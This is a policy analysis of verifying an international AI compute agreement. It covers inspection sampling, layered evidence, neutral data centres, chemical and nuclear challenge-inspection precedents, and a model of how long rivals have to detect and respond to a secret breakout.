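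Australia's alliance with the United States is a more serious limitation, as the Lowy Institute acknowledges. The two countries share intelligence through the Five Eyes partnership, so China would assume that anything an Australian inspector learned could reach the US government. China would be more likely to accept Australians on a mixed team that included engineers from countries it trusted. Such a team would need rules against passing information home, and members would have to decide in advance how to respond to violations.

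## What would inspectors check, and how could many parties trust the same evidence?

Inspectors at a declared data centre would check whether the party has told the truth about its chips and the work they did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists four claims to verify: the chips did the declared work, the work obeyed the rules, the declared chips did no other large jobs, and the party has no large groups of undeclared chips. A visit can produce good evidence for the first three claims but very little about undeclared chips.

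### A visit to a declared data centre

In a hypothetical case, one party has a site with 1,000 servers, each holding eight AI chips. It has given a common inspectorate a list of serial numbers and a log of what the chips did over the past 90 days.

Inspectors start with the paperwork, because they can't tell that a chip is missing without a reliable list of the chips that should be there. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how American officials or auditors could trace a random sample of chips through contracts, shipping documents and warehouse records to the building where they should be. The paper rates this check as weak, because people can forge documents and companies can hide their owners. Many chips also pass through small resellers, which makes it impractical to follow every one.

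At the site, inspectors count the servers and compare serial numbers with the list. Avellar and Grunewald rate this check much more highly, although a serial number sticker is weak evidence on its own. They describe a 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly conspired to smuggle chips to China. The men are accused of setting out non-working replicas with copied serial numbers for inspectors, and one allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors would therefore have to check that the servers work, look for tampered labels and confirm who is showing them around.

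They wouldn't have to open every server. Suppose a site has N servers, d of them are fake, and the inspectors check n at random. Each fake escapes with a probability of about 1 − n/N, so all of them escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. If the inspectors accept a probability β of missing every fake, they need to check about

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

If 20 of 1,000 servers were fake, inspectors would need to check about 139 randomly chosen servers to keep the chance of missing every fake to 5%. Finding one fake would be enough to justify checking the rest.

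| Servers at the site | Fake servers | Servers to check for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 139 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 451 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 950 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 149 |

A site ten times as large needs a sample of almost the same size if the same share of its servers is fake. The rule assumes that inspectors recognise every fake they check. If they recognised only half the fakes they checked, they would need to check 278 servers instead of 139.

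The number of fakes an agreement can tolerate depends on its training threshold. At the approximate chip speed used earlier, the 160 chips in twenty servers would take about six months to perform 10^24 operations, the level at which the MIRI draft bans training, but about 50 years to perform 10^26. An agreement with a high threshold can therefore rely on small samples, as long as somebody adds up the missing chips across all the sites.

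Between visits, cameras could show whether anyone had removed a chip. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, because this needs access to the building but no new technology. Chips could also report their own location. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that answers a server within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of it. But a chip identifies itself with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else.

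The inspectors would also look at the cables. Chips that train a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while chips used to answer customers' questions send out only text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a site into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. If a model has a trillion internal numbers of two bytes each, sending one full update over an outside connection of one gigabit per second would take almost four and a half hours. A training run needs many thousands of updates, but the same connection could carry about 40,000 pages of text every second.

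This check is attractive because inspectors don't need to see any code. But developers are finding ways to train with less frequent exchanges, and a single group could still perform about 4 × 10^23 operations in 90 days. A training run of that size would fall below a threshold of 10^26 operations but would need permission under the MIRI draft.

### Checking what the chips did

The log should list every large job, with the code, the data and the resulting model. Inspectors can check a training run by repeating parts of it. Developers regularly save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. The inspectors pick two consecutive checkpoints at random, redo the training between them and see whether the result matches the second one. If 5% of the segments in a log were false, repeating 59 random segments would give a 95% chance of including at least one false segment.

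Even when the logs are honest, rerunning the training may not reproduce the results exactly, because differences between chips slightly alter them, so inspectors need to know how much variation to allow. Dishonest logs are a harder problem. A developer could join the first half of one training run to the second half of another. Only the join would be false, and by the sampling rule, a single false item is hard to find. Baker and colleagues discuss tests that need little computation and that inspectors could apply to every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the model's internal numbers. An agreement could also require developers to use their training data in a verifiably random order, so that they can't arrange it to produce a result they chose in advance. That requirement doesn't work when a model generates its own training data as it learns, which is now a common part of frontier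 training.

Once the inspectors have confirmed the declared jobs, they can add up the chip-hours those jobs used and compare the total with the chip-hours available. The 8,000 chips were available for 17.3 million chip-hours over the 90 days. If the inspectors could account for 95% of these, the remaining 5% would be enough for about 1.2 × 10^24 operations. This is about 1% of a threshold of 10^26, but more than the MIRI draft would allow for an entire training run. A strict limit requires much more precise accounting than a loose one.

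Power meters give only a rough estimate of how hard the chips were working. Baker and colleagues note that the share of a chip's capacity in use can range from below 1% to around 90%, and that no simple calculation converts power use into a number of operations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from power use, network traffic and similar measurements. Researchers got this result at sites where nobody was trying to fool the software, and they haven't systematically tested the software against operators who disguise their work.

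### Six layers of evidence

Each of these checks has gaps, so Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four claims on its own.

| Layer | Main weakness | What could make up for it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features built into AI chips | The maker or owner may have tampered with the chip | Separate devices that don't rely on the chip | Basic versions exist, but a capable state could probably defeat them |
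| Devices that record traffic between chips | They can't read encrypted data and may see only some of the traffic | Power meters, which register work that sends little data | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors, combined with re-running | They can miss a small share of the computing | Records from the chips themselves | Sensors are simple, but the methods of analysis are unfinished |
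| Whistleblower programmes | A small, loyal team may keep quiet | Sensors, which don't depend on anyone's loyalty | Could start with little preparation |
| Interviews with staff | People may lie convincingly | Logs that inspectors can compare with the answers | Could start with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Governments may be unable to show others their evidence | On-site checks that others can see | Already in use |

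Layers help most when they strengthen the claim that inspectors check least well, because a cheat will focus its efforts there. Suppose inspectors would detect a false log 90% of the time but a secret site only 30% of the time. A sensible cheat would build the secret site, which better meters at declared sites would not help detect. If a whistleblower programme independently had a 40% chance of exposing the site, the chance of detection would rise to 58%.

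Staff are a promising source of information about secret projects because frontier models have needed so many people to build them. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a forbidden project, there would be a 94% chance that at least one of them reported it. For a hand-picked team of 20, the chance would be 18%, and such small teams will become more practical as AI does more of the engineering.

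The layers built into chips are the furthest from ready. Intel reported that researchers had found 55 vulnerabilities during 2024 in the relevant security technologies of Intel and its competitor AMD. Manufacturers can't repair some flaws after a chip leaves the factory. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Ansari rated 20 kinds of hardware control and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. One of them, a tamper-resistant counter of operations inside each chip, might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

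Separate devices could arrive sooner, but researchers disagree about how soon. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues think several months of focused work might be enough to design and deploy some of them. Baker and colleagues are more cautious because precise checks might require a device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions. The longer estimate seems safer for a treaty that has to withstand a government determined to cheat.

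Access can replace some of the verification technology that doesn't exist yet. Scher and Thiergart emphasise that inspectors who can enter buildings and examine code need fewer sophisticated devices. An agreement signed soon would therefore have to be more intrusive than one signed after years of work on the technology, and intrusive checks are the ones governments least want to open to many parties.

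### Getting many governments to trust one device

Both the host and the other parties must be able to trust a meter attached to an AI chip. The host fears that the meter could be used to steal its secrets or sabotage its chips, while the other parties fear that the host has tampered with it.

A modern AI chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to inspect them all without destroying the chip. Taking one chip apart doesn't prove that the next one is the same, so they favour putting the verification functions in separate, much simpler devices, which could use older chips that experts can examine. The parties would agree on an open design, watch the factory make the devices, scan them and take a random sample apart.

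The sampling rule applies here too, except that inspectors destroy the devices they check. Suppose somebody has tampered with 20 of the 1,000 devices a factory made. The parties would have to dismantle about 139 for a 95% chance of finding at least one tampered device. If ten governments each insisted on a separate sample, they would need about 1,390 devices, more than the factory made. If their experts examined one sample together, 139 would be enough for all ten.

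Random selection works well only when many devices have been tampered with. Hiding a large training run might take a thousand false power meters, but Harack and colleagues warn that one compromised device could sometimes expose the data of a whole group of chips. If only one of 1,000 devices were compromised, the parties would have to dismantle 950 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it. A better defence is to limit what any one device can do, for example by disconnecting it from the internet. Two rivals could also build separate recorders for the same data. If the records differed, the parties would know that something was wrong, but not which recorder was at fault.

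Rival states may make good examiners for everyone else. If American and Chinese engineers have both tried to break a device and failed, a government with few experts has some reason to trust it, because each side would have liked to catch the other cheating. That reason disappears if the government suspects that the United States and China have agreed on a hidden way into the device. It would then want at least one expert of its own, or of a trusted ally, present at the tests.

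### A data centre that nobody controls alone

Some checks, such as re-running part of a training run, require access to the developer's code, data and model, which are among its most valuable secrets. The tests may also be secret, because a developer who knew them could prepare a model to pass. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral, mutually verified data centre for such work. It would stand in a third country or belong to an international institution, and the parties would build, guard and monitor it together.

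The agreed devices at the host's data centre would first calculate a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, from the data passing through. Nobody can reconstruct the data from the code, but any change to the data would produce a different code. The host would send the codes to the other parties and keep the data.

Later, the host sends the encrypted data to the neutral site. Computers there recalculate the codes to check whether the host supplied the same data it used originally. They then run the tests and release only the result. This relies partly on confidential computing, a feature that hides data even from the people who operate the machine. Nvidia's H100 chips already have it, but Nvidia did not design that version to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, so the parties would also have to watch the machines closely.

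If the software couldn't decide, the parties could send in human assessors. Harack and colleagues suggest that these assessors might be allowed to transmit only a yes or no for each judgment, perhaps by raising a flag visible from outside. Because assessors would remember what they saw, they might have to stay away from governments and AI companies for years afterwards. In the most sensitive cases they might have to live in isolation, which Harack and colleagues concede would be unworkable in most situations.

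The proposal describes one side proving its compliance to another. With many parties, funding would probably be the easy part, because they could share the cost of the site. Suppose the site cost $100 million a year to run and each party spent another $5 million on its own engineers and guards. Going from two parties to ten would raise the total from $110 million to $150 million but lower each party's share from $55 million to $15 million.

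Time would be harder to share, because every party would want to examine new equipment and software before the site used it. If ten parties each took a month to review an update, one after another, the reviews would take ten months, and developers might have moved on to different chips by then. Joint reviews would avoid most of this delay, but any party with a veto could still hold up a repair it found inconvenient.

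The exposure also grows, even if the site gives only yes-or-no answers. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no answers can pick out one possibility among about a million. If nine foreign governments could each ask 20 questions of their own and then pool the answers, they would have 180. If they instead shared one list of 20 questions, which the host had seen in general terms, and all received the answers, the nine together would learn no more than one would alone. The parties would lose the freedom to follow up their own suspicions, so they might keep a few extra questions for cases where the first answers were worrying.

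### Separating the result from the secrets

Verification involves a tradeoff between transparency and security. Daley, in War on the Rocks, argues that inspections must therefore be designed to meet a requirement he calls filterability. The evidence of compliance has to be separable from everything else the inspectors might learn, since a promise to ignore the rest isn't enough. The inspected party also has to be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on.

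Harack and colleagues report that measuring a chip's power use 1,000 times a second can reveal data from a model running on it, even if the chip uses confidential computing. Combined totals don't carry the same danger and can still help inspectors estimate how much computing took place. The parties could agree on a power meter that physically cannot report anything more detailed than an hourly total for a large group of chips. The host could test the meter before installing it, so it wouldn't have to trust anyone's good intentions.

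Checking that outside connections are slow does well by Daley's standard, because inspectors can measure a cable's capacity without reading the data it carries. A list of serial numbers does fairly well, though it reveals how much computing power the party has. Interviews and code reviews do badly, since an engineer who has read a rival's training code will remember some of it. The checks that need little preparation are therefore often the worst at protecting secrets.

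One part of the requirement is especially hard to meet when there are many parties. An inspected party can perhaps examine a common inspectorate's computers to check what it has kept, but it can't check whether nine governments have deleted their copies. The raw readings should therefore stay in one place that the host can help guard, and the other parties should receive only the results unless there is a serious dispute. Daley considers it unproven that any system could meet the full requirement against a capable government.

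### Checking limits on research

Power meters and cameras are much less useful for checking limits on research, because early experiments can be very small. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis that found about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. The MIRI draft would let people keep up to 16 such chips without declaring them, so researchers could have developed many of these innovations outside its monitoring.

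Larger experiments leave more evidence for inspectors to find. Ideas that succeed on a few chips often disappoint at scale, and some of the most valuable ones show their full benefit only in large training runs. A secret group that kept its experiments small could collect promising ideas but couldn't tell which would work at scale. That would slow the group down, but it could save its ideas and test them if the agreement collapsed.

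Scher lists 28 possible measures, including a few that discourage research without verifying anything. They fall into four groups:

| Target | Measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblower rewards, search warrants, sting operations |
| Organisations that have declared themselves | 12 | Resident auditors, automated code review, advance approval of research plans |
| Declared chips | 5 | Checks of training code, data and the questions users put to AI systems |
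| Spread of dangerous knowledge and systems | 3 | Restrictions on sharing algorithms or AI that can do AI research |

Some of these methods have long precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and an AI inspectorate could keep auditors inside the leading laboratories. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For research, Scher suggests also offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

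Other measures would be much more intrusive. Inspectors could monitor researchers' work computers, and AI software could read all of a laboratory's code and flag only what looked forbidden. Someone would have to verify that the software had seen all the code and that nobody had manipulated it. Lie detectors have also been proposed, although scientists haven't established that they are reliable for screening.

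The number of people to watch is manageable. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI, and guesses that a legal ban would reduce their effort to between 1 and 10% of its previous level. If 30,000 people had been doing the work, that would leave the equivalent of 300 to 3,000. Scher calls the estimate speculative, and it may be too low for a state that secretly supports the research, because its scientists would have little to fear from the police. AI systems that do research would be easier to copy and hide than human researchers, though monitoring them would raise fewer legal objections.

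Evidence about research is also harder to share among many parties. Nine governments can all check the same meter reading, but if a scientist tells one of them about a secret project, that government may have to conceal the scientist's name, and the other eight must decide whether to believe an anonymous report. The report would be more convincing if it led inspectors to something everyone could examine, such as undeclared chips or experimental records, but a team that worked only with a whiteboard and eight chips might leave no such evidence.

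### What companies and governments have tried

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published results from testing each other's models. Each company used the other's models through the interface that software developers normally use, with some safeguards switched off to avoid interfering with the tests. Neither received the other's complete models or training records. Both reported weaknesses in their own models as well as in their competitor's. Each chose its own tests and neither tried to reproduce the other's scores, so the exercise could not show whether two testers would reach the same result.

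The international network of AI safety institutes, a group of government testing bodies, has come closer to answering that question. In November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers examined a version of Llama 3.1 in the network's first joint exercise. In 2025, institutes from more countries joined exercises to test models in ten languages and then to test AI agents. Access was easy in the early exercises because anyone could download the models, but agreeing on findings was harder. The testers found that small differences in method could change the results, and that automated graders and human reviewers sometimes disagreed about the same answer.

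An AI agreement that relied on such tests would have to specify the instructions, the number of attempts and the scoring method. Otherwise, governments testing the same model honestly could report different results. China did not take part in these exercises, so they provide little evidence about whether rivals would accept each other's findings.

Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have tried something closer to the neutral data centre. According to Baker and colleagues, they used confidential computing in a pilot project to run safety tests without exposing private information. This was useful practice, but the participants were cooperating, and a government trying to steal a model would be a much harder test of the technology.

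In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside it. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators could watch a model being developed, whereas earlier testers received a finished one. How much other governments could rely on the evaluators would depend on which systems they could access, who paid them, and whether they could report a problem without the company's approval.

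All of these trials examined the behaviour of models that a developer had agreed to show, and none tested whether inspectors could catch a developer hiding a training run. Inspections of exported chips offer some practice in finding missing hardware, but an AI agreement would need trials in which one team tried to hide work from another. Harack and colleagues point out that American and Soviet specialists developed nuclear verification methods together during the Cold War, and Shih and colleagues discuss how China and the United States could conduct mutually trusted research on verifying AI. The two countries could begin with a small cluster that holds no secrets, let engineers from several countries install the meters, and give another team a few months to try to evade the meters.

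## Who could trigger an inspection, and would the answer come in time?

Good instruments help little unless inspectors reach the right building early enough for the other parties to act on what they find. An inspection can be triggered by a regular schedule, a request from one party, a council vote, or an alarm set off by monitoring data.

| Trigger | Who can block it | What a mistake costs | What more parties change |
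|---|---|---|---|
| Routine schedule | Only the host, by breaking the rules | One wasted visit | Little, unless they bring more sites |
| Request by one party | A large majority of a council | The accuser's credibility, and perhaps a challenge in return | More possible accusers, who may wait for one another |
| Council vote | A minority, or one member with a veto | The council's authority | Votes take longer to gather |
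| Automatic alarm | Whoever sets the alarm level or controls the data | A needless inspection, and less attention to the next alarm | More false alarms if they bring more sites |

Routine visits are the easiest inspections to accept because they don't imply suspicion of anyone. The American Chemical Society counts more than 5,500 inspections by the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, in over 80 countries between April 1997 and June 2014. But inspectors had reached only about 2,000 of more than 5,000 declared industrial sites by then. Routine visits also catch a short breach only by luck. If inspectors visit a data centre twice a year on random dates, the chance that at least one visit falls during a 90-day training run is about 43%. An operator who knew the dates could start the run after one visit and finish before the next.

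### A request by one party

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any party request a challenge inspection anywhere on another party's territory, including sites nobody has declared. The article encourages the accuser to ask for an explanation first, which the accused must give within ten days, but the accuser can skip this step. The OPCW's director-general then sends a team. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) sets out the later deadlines and reports on a workshop where 28 experts worked through an imaginary case.

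| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The council may stop the inspection | Within 12 hours of receiving the request |
| The accused state gets notice | At least 12 hours before the team reaches the country |
| The team gets into the site | Within 108 hours of reaching the country |
| The inspection ends | After 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more |
| The team writes a preliminary report | Within 72 hours of the end |
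| The team finishes a draft of the final report | Within 20 days of the end |

With the minimum notice, the inspection would end in eight and a half days and the preliminary report would be ready three days later. That is fast compared with a training run that lasts months.

The council has 41 members and can stop an inspection only if three quarters of them, or 31, consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. If both sit on the council, 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if any nine of them decline to vote against it. In a small agreement where every party had a seat, this rule would give the council almost no power to stop inspections. With ten parties, all eight parties other than the accuser and the accused would have to oppose an inspection to stop it. With fewer than eight parties, too few could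 vote to reach three quarters.

The 108 hours would be a bigger problem for AI than for chemistry. Traces of a nerve agent are hard to scrub out of a building, but an operator could stop a training run and delete its records in minutes. Inspectors guarding the exits of a chemical site are not allowed to search private cars, and Tucker notes that staff could use them to carry out incriminating documents. A model with a trillion internal numbers, at two bytes each, would fit on a two-terabyte drive the size of a phone. Thousands of AI chips and their cooling equipment are much harder to move. A challenge inspection would therefore be better at exposing an undeclared data centre than at proving what a declared one did last week, unless sealed meters had already recorded it.

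Hosts can also negotiate managed access, which limits inspections to protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. British officials concluded from practice inspections at their own government sites that no building is too sensitive for some form of access. In the workshop's imaginary case, the host let inspectors into five of a laboratory's 15 rooms, picked at random. If something had been hidden in one room, the inspectors would have had a one-in-three chance of entering that room. Several participants thought random selection was the wrong technique for a laboratory and better suited to rows of bunkers that all look alike. Data halls full of identical servers are more like the bunkers than the laboratory.

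### Why nobody had asked

*Reinforcing the Global Norm Against Chemical Weapons Use* (Masterson, 2021) reports that no challenge inspection had yet taken place, although the OPCW had rehearsed several. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Cuba had accused the United States, but neither accuser asked for an inspection.

Tucker mentions that the decision to request an inspection depends partly on politics, the need to protect intelligence sources, and fear that the accused will demand an inspection in return. An inspection that finds nothing also embarrasses the government that requested it, and a guilty state could present it as proof of innocence. To use invented numbers, suppose a government is 80% sure of a breach and thinks inspectors would have a 40% chance of proving it. The request then has a 32% chance of success. If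 a failed request would do the government half as much harm as a successful one would do it good, the expected harm (0.68 × 0.5 = 0.34) is slightly larger than the expected benefit (0.32). The government therefore doesn't ask, even though it is fairly confident of a breach.

Syria is the hardest case to explain. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, gave up its declared stockpile, and went on using chemical weapons. Paul Walker of the environmental group Green Cross asked why the United States hadn't requested an inspection if it knew enough about Syria's chemical sites to bomb them in April 2018. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) takes up his question.

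Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states don't request challenge inspections when the violator has a great power as its patron, as Syria had Russia. But Russia could not have stopped an inspection in the OPCW's council, where blocking one would have taken 31 votes. Syria was unlikely to get that many, since the council passed a decision against it in July 2020 by 29 votes to 3, with nine abstentions, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Russia's protection mattered more at the UN Security Council, where Russia vetoed an extension of the body that was identifying the attackers. Governments may have doubted that Syria would admit the inspectors, or that it would face any consequences if it refused.

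A larger membership gives an honest accuser more possible partners. Several governments could request an inspection together, so the accused couldn't easily retaliate against all of them. But each government might prefer to leave the accusation to others, as it might with monitoring.

### When a council has to approve

The nuclear test ban treaty has the opposite voting rule to the Chemical Weapons Convention. An on-site inspection would need 30 votes from a council of 51, which would have 96 hours to decide. Abstaining would therefore help the accused, whereas under the Convention it helps the accuser. This difference could decide most AI cases, because many governments would rather not offend Washington or Beijing. The MIRI draft treaty goes further, because it would let either country veto an inspection of its own sites.

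The IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, can ask for a special inspection if a state's information isn't good enough for the agency to do its job. No government has to make an accusation first. If the state refuses, the agency's board can declare access essential and urgent.

The agency tried this with North Korea in 1993. North Korea had declared a small amount of separated plutonium, but the inspectors' samples suggested that it had produced more. American satellite photographs also showed two sites that seemed to hold undeclared nuclear waste. Hans Blix, the director general, asked for access to the sites on 9 February, and the board backed him on 25 February. On 12 March, North Korea announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The board referred the case to the Security Council, which in May called on North Korea to reconsider. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in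 June, a day before it would have taken effect. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its reactor but put off the inspection. Inspectors never got that access, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

The agency had carried out a special inspection in Romania only a year before, but at the invitation of a new government that wanted its predecessor's work examined. An inspectorate that can make its own accusations doesn't have to wait for timid governments to make them. It still can't stop a host from leaving the treaty to avoid an inspection, although a refusal at least gives every party a visible warning.

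### An alarm that no government has to raise

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose automatic triggers for challenge inspections. No government would then have to make an accusation, so none would have to reveal a source or offend a patron. The proposal leaves open the important question of how to calibrate the triggers.

Suppose an inspectorate gets one reading a day from each of 40 data centres. Without a hidden run, each site's readings follow a bell curve around their usual level, and each day's reading is independent of the last. A hidden 90-day run raises one site's readings by one standard deviation.

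| Alarm level (standard deviations above normal) | False alarms a year | Chance of detecting the hidden run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 87% |
| 3.5 | 3 | 43% |
| 4 | One every two years | 11% |

A small change in the alarm level therefore determines whether the system catches most cheats or few of them. The inspectorate could do much better by averaging each site's readings over a month, because random scatter mostly cancels out. With the alarm level at 3.5 standard deviations of the monthly average, it would get one false alarm in about nine years and detect a run that filled the month 98% of the time, but it would have to wait a month for the answer. Real workloads also don't follow a bell curve exactly, so a popular new product could raise readings at honest sites for weeks.

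The number of false alarms depends on the number of sites, so a new party without data centres would add none. But every party would care about the alarm level. Countries with many data centres would want it high, and their rivals would want it low. If the level were public, a cheat could stay just under it, but if it were secret, the parties would have to trust whoever chose it. As a compromise, the parties could agree on how many false alarms a year they could tolerate and let the inspectorate's technical staff find the level that produced that number. The staff could test it on old data from sites the inspectorate had already inspected.

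Even then, somebody could deliberately trigger alarms with harmless activity until the inspectors stopped taking them seriously. The alarms would also miss any site without meters, so the search for hidden data centres would still depend on governments being willing to share intelligence. And the host could still refuse to let the inspectors in. Automatic triggers look more useful for prompting questions than for replacing government requests. Twenty challenge inspections a year would probably be too many, though twenty questions a year to data centre operators would be tolerable.

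### How long is the response window?

The response window is the time between the start of a secret advance and the point when a response would be too late. In a November 2026 paper, Gan works out how this window changes during a pause between two countries. The follower starts six months behind the leader. It would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped, because it learns much of what it knows from the leader and has less to learn as it gets closer.

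Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so a country that started cheating later would have more computing power and would need less time to catch up, even though the gap between their models stays the same. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years. A one-year limit for detecting a breach might work at the start of the pause. But if the follower began cheating after a year and the other side took ten months to notice, the follower would already have overtaken.

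The amount of monitoring, *m*, is the average number of times a month that it would expose a secret advance. If the window is *w* months, the chance of catching a cheat in time is

1 − e^(−mw)

In the example, each country values cooperation at 2.5, an open race at 1 and a successful breakout at 3.2. A cheat that the other side catches in time ends up in the race. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of getting caught in time reaches about 32%, because the cheat then expects 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5. To reach that chance, the countries need

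m = 0.383 ÷ w

Halving the window therefore doubles the monitoring required. Each country loses 27 × *m* to this monitoring and won't accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of the monitoring needed | Gain from cooperating | Can cooperation last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.5 | Yes |
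| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 1.5 | No |

After 18.9 months, the window shrinks to 6.9 months and the cost of monitoring equals the gain. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could last until month 31.8. Cooperation would be harder between more equal countries. A follower that had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the original cost, the two countries could not start to cooperate.

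These figures come from illustrative assumptions and are not estimates of how long a real agreement would last. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides some of the values he gives the two countries. The model also assumes that every finding is true, and that overtaking the paused leader is decisive in itself. In the same scenario, a leader that waited out a full 36-month pause would still reach the most advanced level of AI first. If only reaching that level first mattered, the follower would have much less reason to cheat.

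The mechanism seems more reliable than the dates. In this model, the window shrinks only because the stock of chips keeps growing, so an agreement that froze the number of chips as well as AI training would stop it from shrinking.

A 32% chance of detection is enough to deter a government that calculates as the model assumes, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. The countries would need six times as much monitoring to cut that success rate to 10%. That much monitoring would cost each country more than three times what it gains from cooperating, even at the start of the pause.

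### What more parties would do to the window

Gan's model has only two countries, so any conclusion about a third goes beyond it, but some of its results give an idea of what might happen with three.

Additional parties could make monitoring cheaper for the two leaders by detecting a breach earlier or sharing the cost, but they could also take longer to agree on a response. In Gan's example, a one-month delay between a finding and the response shortens cooperation from 18.9 months to 14.8, and a two-month delay shortens it to 10.9. But if the other parties also halved the leaders' monitoring costs, cooperation could last 25.4 months even with a two-month delay. The delay would have to reach about three and a half months to cancel out the saving.

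Extra countries that could themselves break out are more troublesome. Suppose the monitoring cost in the model is the cost of watching one country. If three such countries each watched the other two, each would pay twice that, and cooperation would never start. If a common inspectorate watched each country once and the three split the cost, each would pay only the cost of watching one country. The length of the agreement would then depend on the country with the shortest window. If the third country had as much computing power as the leader and was six months behind, even the shared cost would be too high.

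A third country would also complicate the response. In the model, the leader answers a breakout by restarting its own development. With three countries, that restart would threaten the one that had kept its promise, and that country might restart too. But a race among three countries might frighten them all more than a race between two, so each might be willing to give up more to avoid it. A party with no frontier developer raises few of these problems, because it would take years to catch up and the other parties would have plenty of time to notice.

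### From a question to a response

UNIDIR notes that violations must be detected early enough for the other parties to respond, individually or collectively. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for increasingly severe responses. Its members first consider the evidence. If a state ignores a request to correct the problem, they can suspend some of its rights under the treaty. After that, they can recommend joint measures, such as sanctions, and refer the case to the United Nations. Masterson notes that the convention doesn't list the rights a violator could lose, and warns that too harsh a penalty might lead the state to leave the treaty.

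This process took four years in Syria's case, whereas the longest window in Gan's example is one year. Government forces used sarin and chlorine in late March 2017, and OPCW investigators formally blamed the government in April 2020. That July, the council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons, and Syria missed the deadline. The members suspended its right to vote in April 2021.

All the steps in enforcing an AI agreement would have to fit into the window. If detection took three months, the inspection 12 days, the council's debate two months and the restart of a rival programme another month, the total would be about 6.4 months. In Gan's example, that would be soon enough 18 months into the pause, but too late after 24 months. The council's debate is probably the easiest step to shorten. The parties could decide in advance what follows from each kind of finding, and let the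 council block a penalty but not delay it. The World Trade Organization already works this way when a member asks to retaliate against another that has ignored a ruling: the request succeeds unless every member opposes it.

The early steps suit collective action because they take little effort and are easy to reverse. An operator could have two days to explain an alarm, and inspectors could visit if the explanation was poor. Suppliers could stop selling chips to a country that kept the inspectors out, but that wouldn't stop a training run on chips the country already has. Scher and colleagues would support going as far as disrupting the project. A government that didn't want to attack a data centre might restart its own AI development instead, and it would be reluctant to wait for a vote first.

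The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out the general rules for treaties, lets the other parties suspend a treaty after a serious breach if they all agree. One party can also suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes the position of every party, as a breakout might. It normally has to give three months' notice, except in cases of special urgency.

Finke recommends four months' notice for leaving an AI agreement, less than most of the 86 agreements he compares it with require. That may be sensible for a country that wants to leave for its own reasons. But if a country had to wait four months before responding to another party's breach, cooperation in Gan's example would last only about four months. An agreement would therefore need a faster way out for a party that could show it was responding to a breach. To keep governments from inventing breaches, the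 agreement could require the inspectorate to confirm either the breach or the accused state's refusal to admit inspectors.
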